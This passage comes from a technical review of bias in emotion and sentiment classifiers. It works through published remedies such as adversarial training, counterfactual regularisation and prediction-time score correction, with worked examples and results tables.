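A stereotype can have this effect without changing overall accuracy. Suppose women wrote 100 ambiguous texts, 50 of them sad and 50 angry. Readers who guess at random get half of each right. Readers who expect women to be sad might answer "sadness" 70% of the time. They then get 35 of the sad texts and 15 of the angry ones right, which is still 50 in total, but they miss 70% of the angry texts instead of 50%.

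Li and colleagues found that adding the writer's demographics to the prompt improved the language models' labels by a small but statistically significant amount. This differs slightly from what Weber and colleagues found, but the two findings can both be right, because Weber and colleagues studied ambiguous texts, whereas Li and colleagues used ordinary social media posts, more than half of them with images. A small average gain is also compatible with stereotyping. If 60 of the 100 texts in the example were sad and 40 angry, the readers who expect sadness would get 54 right instead of 50, but would still miss 70% of the angry women.

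Sites that classify comments therefore have a good reason to leave the writer's gender or race out of the prompt. The possible gain from including this information is small, and it could trigger the associations that appear when researchers ask models how "a Black male" would feel.

Leaving out the writer's identity won't help when writers state it themselves, as people on Reddit often do with openings like "As a disabled woman, I...". The persona results are most relevant to these comments, because Okawa and colleagues used almost the same words to set up their personas. A researcher could add such openings to posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions, then check whether the model's errors change with the identity. If adding "As a disabled woman" made the model label grateful posts as frustrated, the 26.5% would be a problem for real classifiers and not just for models given personas.

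## Remedies that change the training objective or the prediction step

Developers can change the training objective to penalize a model for treating groups differently. People who cannot retrain a model can correct its scores afterwards. Other remedies change the training data, as with the gender-swapped copies of comments added for KOTE, or the model's input, as with semantic blinding.

### A penalty for linking fear with women

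Sen and Ganguly (2020), in *Towards Socially Responsible AI*, trained an emotion classifier to identify the emotion in a sentence while doing badly at a second task based on a stereotype. For the stereotype that women are fearful, the second task is in effect to tell which of the fearful sentences mention a woman. Both tasks use the same layer of the network, so training should remove information about gender from that layer.

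Training maximises this quantity:

L = P(y | x) − w Σᵢ P(bᵢ | x)

P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct emotion y for sentence x. P(bᵢ | x) is the probability it gives to the correct answer for stereotype i, and w is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose one version of the model gives the correct emotion a probability of 0.90 and the correct gender 0.80, while another gives them 0.85 and 0.50. With w = 1, L is 0.10 for the first version and 0.35 for the second, so training favours the second, which is worse at predicting gender. With w = 0.1, the values are 0.82 and 0.80, so training favours the first, which is better at predicting emotion. Developers normally tune such a weight, but Sen and Ganguly's formula has none, which is equivalent to setting w = 1.

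The model was trained and tested on the balanced sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, where half of the sentences that a fair model labels as fear should be about women.

| Model | Accuracy | Fear predictions about women | Anger predictions about men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ordinary, with a limit on large weights | 86% | 79% | 38% |
| Gender-neutral word embeddings | 74% | 100% | 76% |
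| Gender penalty | 94% | 50% | 58% |
| Gender and race penalties | 91% | 56% | 59% |

(The paper's formula defines the fear figure as the share of sentences about women that the model labels as fear. But a model that did this to 79% of them could not be 86% accurate, so the figure must be the share of fear predictions that are about women.)

The gender penalty removed the imbalance in fear and raised accuracy, although the researchers had expected fairness to reduce accuracy slightly. In a perfectly balanced corpus, gender does not help predict emotion, so a model that uses it makes more mistakes. In real comments, where gender and emotion are often correlated, the penalty could reduce accuracy. The result for anger is weaker. The two ordinary models were skewed in opposite directions, which suggests that these percentages vary a lot with small changes in training.

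The main reason for caution is that the emotional sentences contain only 40 different emotion words, so a model that memorised them would label every emotional test sentence correctly. An accuracy of 94% is therefore little evidence of how well the model would classify Reddit comments. Sen and Ganguly also had to know the gender and race in every training sentence, and to decide in advance which stereotypes to penalise.

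The formula has a weakness too. It rewards the part of the network that predicts gender for being wrong, and that part can be wrong by always predicting the opposite gender. The shared layer could then still distinguish women from men perfectly.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training avoids this weakness. A second network, the adversary, tries its best to guess the group from the classifier's internal numbers, while the classifier learns to make it fail. The classifier minimises

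classification loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ is the weight. The method needs a group label for each training text but no identity terms, so it can also address bias about the people who write.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) applied adversarial training to tweets, using emojis as sentiment labels and dialect as a stand-in for race. By the end of training, the adversary predicted race correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers then trained a new network on the finished classifier's internal numbers. It predicted race correctly 56% of the time, and 60% on new tweets, compared with 64.5% when the classifier had no adversarial training. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. An adversary's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, and Elazar and Goldberg warn developers not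 to rely on adversarial training to remove it.

A classifier can treat groups more equally even if its internal representations still reveal which group a writer belongs to. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) used tweets from the same 2016 corpus but skewed the training data, so that 80% of the tweets in AAVE were happy and 80% of those in standard English were sad. The test data was balanced. The table shows the difference in recall between the dialects, in percentage points.

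| Training | Accuracy | Recall gap, one sentiment | Recall gap, the other sentiment | Dialect recovered from internal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% |
| Several different adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% |

The last version adds a penalty that makes the adversaries detect different traces of dialect. The gaps shrank considerably, although another program could still identify the dialect almost as well as before. For a site that acts only on the predictions, the smaller gaps matter more than whether the dialect can still be identified.

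Accuracy rose because the test tweets were balanced, so guessing the sentiment from the dialect no longer helped. On tweets skewed like the training data, it would still help, and the adversarial model might do worse than the ordinary one.

As Han and colleagues raised the weight λ from 0.01 to about 1, accuracy rose and the gaps narrowed. Above about 16, the model became more biased again.

### Gender bias in emotion detection

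Odbal, Zhang and Ananiadou (2022), in *Examining and mitigating gender bias in text emotion detection task*, compared several remedies for gender bias in emotion classification. They prepared datasets labelled for emotion and gender, then trained separate models on female and male data from gender-balanced samples. The models trained on female data often did better, which a shortage of male examples cannot explain because the samples were balanced. For some emotions, the female and male models showed opposite trends, so a single average would hide part of the difference.

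The researchers also tested how well a model could predict gender from emotion-related data. If the features that express an emotion also reveal gender, a remedy that removes gender information will remove some information about the emotion too. Odbal and colleagues raise this concern about earlier methods, and are also concerned that those methods need balanced or gender-swapped data.

They tried several alternatives:

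- A product of experts combines the main model during training with one that relies on the biased cues. The main model then has less reason to learn those cues itself.
- Weights make some training examples count more than others. In its standard form, focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one at p = 0.4 keeps 36%, so training concentrates on the hard cases.
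- Adversarial training works as described above.

Adversarial training reduced performance the least relative to the bias it removed. It lowered a recall-based measure of bias by about 0.02 to 0.03 and performance by less than one point. A reduction of 0.025 would close half of a five-point gap between women and men, but only an eighth of a 20-point gap. Han and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction, but they had added much of the bias to the training data themselves.

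### A swap test inside the training

Counterfactual regularisation makes the swap test part of the training. For each comment x, a program creates a version x′ with a different identity term, and the model gets a penalty if its raw numbers z for the two versions differ:

total loss = Σ loss(x, y) + λ Σ |z(x) − z(x′)|

The earlier bus comment had an anger score of 0.08 with "Muslim" and 0.02 with "Christian". The corresponding values of z are −2.44 and −3.89, so the penalty is 1.45 × λ. Unlike data augmentation, this method penalises the difference directly.

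In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested it on toxicity, a related task, using 160,000 Wikipedia comments for training. They compared it with augmentation and with placeholders like those in GoEmotions. The gaps in the table are average score differences between swapped versions of non-toxic comments from another forum.

| Method | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, other terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
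|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Regularisation, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Regularisation gave the best result, with practically no change in overall accuracy. The placeholder took on some of the toxicity of the comments in which it appeared, so it made both sentences look equally toxic. Neither method helped much with identity terms missing from the researchers' list.

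There is less evidence on sentiment. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports that gender-swapped training reduced a sentiment classifier's gender bias but did not remove it, probably because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". The same classifier gave more negative scores when "straight" replaced "gay". The cause was "straight to video", a common way to criticise a film, so a biased score for an identity term need not reflect attitudes towards the group.

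### Three versions of one comment

Yang, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *BiasHeal*, proposed correcting a sentiment tool's output without access to the tool's code or training data.

Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, offer a simple way to do this for gender. A program finds gendered words such as "wife" and "son", leaving out names. It writes one version of the text with the opposite gender and one with neutral words, has the tool score all three, and combines the scores:

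corrected score = p₁ × original + p₂ × swapped + p₃ × neutral

The weights add up to 1, and each is one third unless the user has a reason to trust one version more.

In one example, the SentimentR package scored "My daughter is in an earthquake" at 0.04, the version with "son" at −0.20 and the version with "child" at 0.04. The corrected score is the average of the three, −0.04, whether the writer mentioned a daughter or a son. With the study's threshold of −0.05 for negative texts, the tool originally classified only the sentence about the son as negative. After the correction, it classifies neither as negative. Most people would call a child in an earthquake bad news, so the method made the two results equal by changing the better one.

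Even this equality depends on the weights. If the original version has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, the sentence about the daughter scores −0.02 and the one about the son −0.08, and only the sentence about the son is again classified as negative.

Yeganegi and colleagues also propose a bias index:

index = |original − neutral| + |swapped − neutral|

The index is 0.24 for the daughter and 0.49 for "wife". The tool gave "wife" and "husband" the same score, −0.20, and reacted only to the word "spouse", which scored 0.04. VADER and TextBlob got a perfect index of 0 on all the earthquake sentences because they rated every one as neutral. The researchers acknowledge that a useless model can pass this way.

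The study then applied the method to 10,053 posts about the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, using GPT-3.5 to find and replace the gendered words. Only 137 posts contained any, so the correction needed 274 extra sentiment scores. It barely changed the overall results of any of the five tools. The study did not compare the corrected scores with human labels, so it does not show whether the correction made the scores more accurate.

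The method fails when a comment's meaning depends on gender. "My wife is pregnant!" is happy news, but "My husband is pregnant!" reads like a joke or a mistake. If the comment scores 0.6 with "wife", −0.1 with "husband" and 0.5 with "spouse", the correction lowers the original's score to 0.33.

Misogynistic comments are a more serious problem. Suppose an emotion classifier gives "Women belong in the kitchen" a contempt score of 0.70, the version with "Men" 0.25 and the version with "People" 0.10. The corrected score is 0.35, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer detect the contempt. Swapping the words can also make comparisons meaningless. "The women got half of what the men were paid" becomes "The people got half of what the people were paid".

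A large difference between the three versions can therefore mean either that the tool is biased or that gender matters to the comment. Sending such comments to a person would be safer than averaging the scores automatically.

### Can equal scores hide hostility?

A common objection to all these methods, illustrated by the misogyny example, is that a model made to ignore which group a comment mentions can miss hostility that depends on the group. For example, Garg and colleagues note that people use "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight".

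Their own results partly support the objection. With λ = 5, their model missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, about a third, were toxic because of the particular group they mentioned.

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*. They tried four ways of adding swapped copies to Dutch training posts. Recall for offensive posts fell from 0.91 to about 0.80, while recall for harmless posts rose from 0.72 to between 0.81 and 0.84. The site would miss about ten more of every 100 offensive posts but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Ignoring the group may not be the only cause of these changes, because the copies also made the training set several times larger and included odd sentences, such as one where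 "speak Dutch" had become "speak Latina".

The objection is often weaker for emotion classifiers than for hate speech detectors. "I'm sick of women" and "I'm sick of men" are both angry, even if a site's rules treat them differently. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) even say that group words play no special role in sentiment analysis. Garg and colleagues expect exceptions in sentiment analysis too, and they are probably right, because contempt, one of KOTE's labels, depends more on stereotypes about the group than anger does.

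Another reply is that the rest of the comment usually shows the hostility. In KOTE, comments about women still got more negative scores after the researchers masked the gender words. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues hid the group's name in 500 posts from the social network Gab that a language model had rated as most likely with the original group. They then picked the right group from four options 75% of the time. A classifier can use the same clues without relying on the group's name, though a short comment like "Women belong in the kitchen" contains few other clues.

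The most practical reply is to require equal scores only where the groups are interchangeable. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each sentence was after one group's name replaced another's, and kept only the new sentences at least as likely as the original. This would rule out replacing "Mexicans" with "women" in a demand that Mexicans go back to their countries. On two hate speech collections, the filtered method reached F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.82, compared with 0.73 and 0.79 for ordinary training. Masking the group words scored 0.71 on both.

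The filter protected accuracy, but the model's equal treatment extended beyond the intended limits. On the first collection, the average difference between swapped versions of stereotypical sentences fell from 2.22 to 0.75, even though the groups in those sentences are not interchangeable. Similarly, when Garg and colleagues applied their penalty only to non-toxic comments, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the model's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, and the model uses those representations in every comment.

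Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make the objection more generally. They found that a language model could pass 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks by treating all groups alike. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require a model to recognise a difference between groups, for example that assuming a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than assuming the same of an atheist. Prompts telling models to be unbiased, like the one Herbert and colleagues tried, made three large models worse at recognising such differences in almost every test. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it when told to be fair. Wang and colleagues argue that these differences matter to moderators, who must decide which comments to review first.

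A site can score emotion and hostility towards a group separately, using an emotion classifier that ignores group words and a hostility classifier that takes them into account. Corpora such as *Us vs. Them* and KOLD already have labels for the hostility task.

### All the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs | How researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and capping comments (GoEmotions) | Training corpus | Word lists and human review | No test of bias |
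| Placeholders for identity terms | Training texts | List of terms | No test of bias in GoEmotions; swap test for toxicity |
| Gender-swapped copies (KOTE) | Training data | Pairs of gender words | Swap test; error-rate gaps in sexism detection |
| Removing posts that name politicians | Training data | Names known in advance | Score differences between parties |
| Semantic blinding | What the model receives | Emotional values for words, grammar analysis | Score differences between parties |
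| Replacing names with invented ones | Text to be classified | Program that finds names | Consistency and accuracy of ratings |
| Editing a lexicon | Values of single words | Knowing which terms to check | No test of the repair |
| Tuning on community texts (Latimer) | Model's weights | Texts from many communities | Error-rate gap between dialects |
| Training for equal scores across dialects | Model's weights | The same messages in two dialects | Swap test for dialect |
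| Activation steering | Internal numbers during prediction | Open model, messages in two dialects | Swap test for dialect |
| Debiasing prompts | Instructions to the model | Access to the model | Swap test on captions |
| Fine-tuning on swapped captions | Model's weights | Labelled captions, a model open to fine-tuning | Swap test on captions |
| Multi-objective learning | Training objective | Group labels, list of stereotypes | Balance of predictions on template sentences |
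| Adversarial training | Training objective | Group label for each training text | Recall gaps; recovery of the group from internal numbers |
| Counterfactual regularisation | Training objective | List of identity terms | Swap test for toxicity and hate speech |
| Correction at prediction time | Final score | Substitute words, three scores per text | Swap test |
| Correcting totals for known errors | Reported share of an emotion | Error rates for each group | Worked example only |
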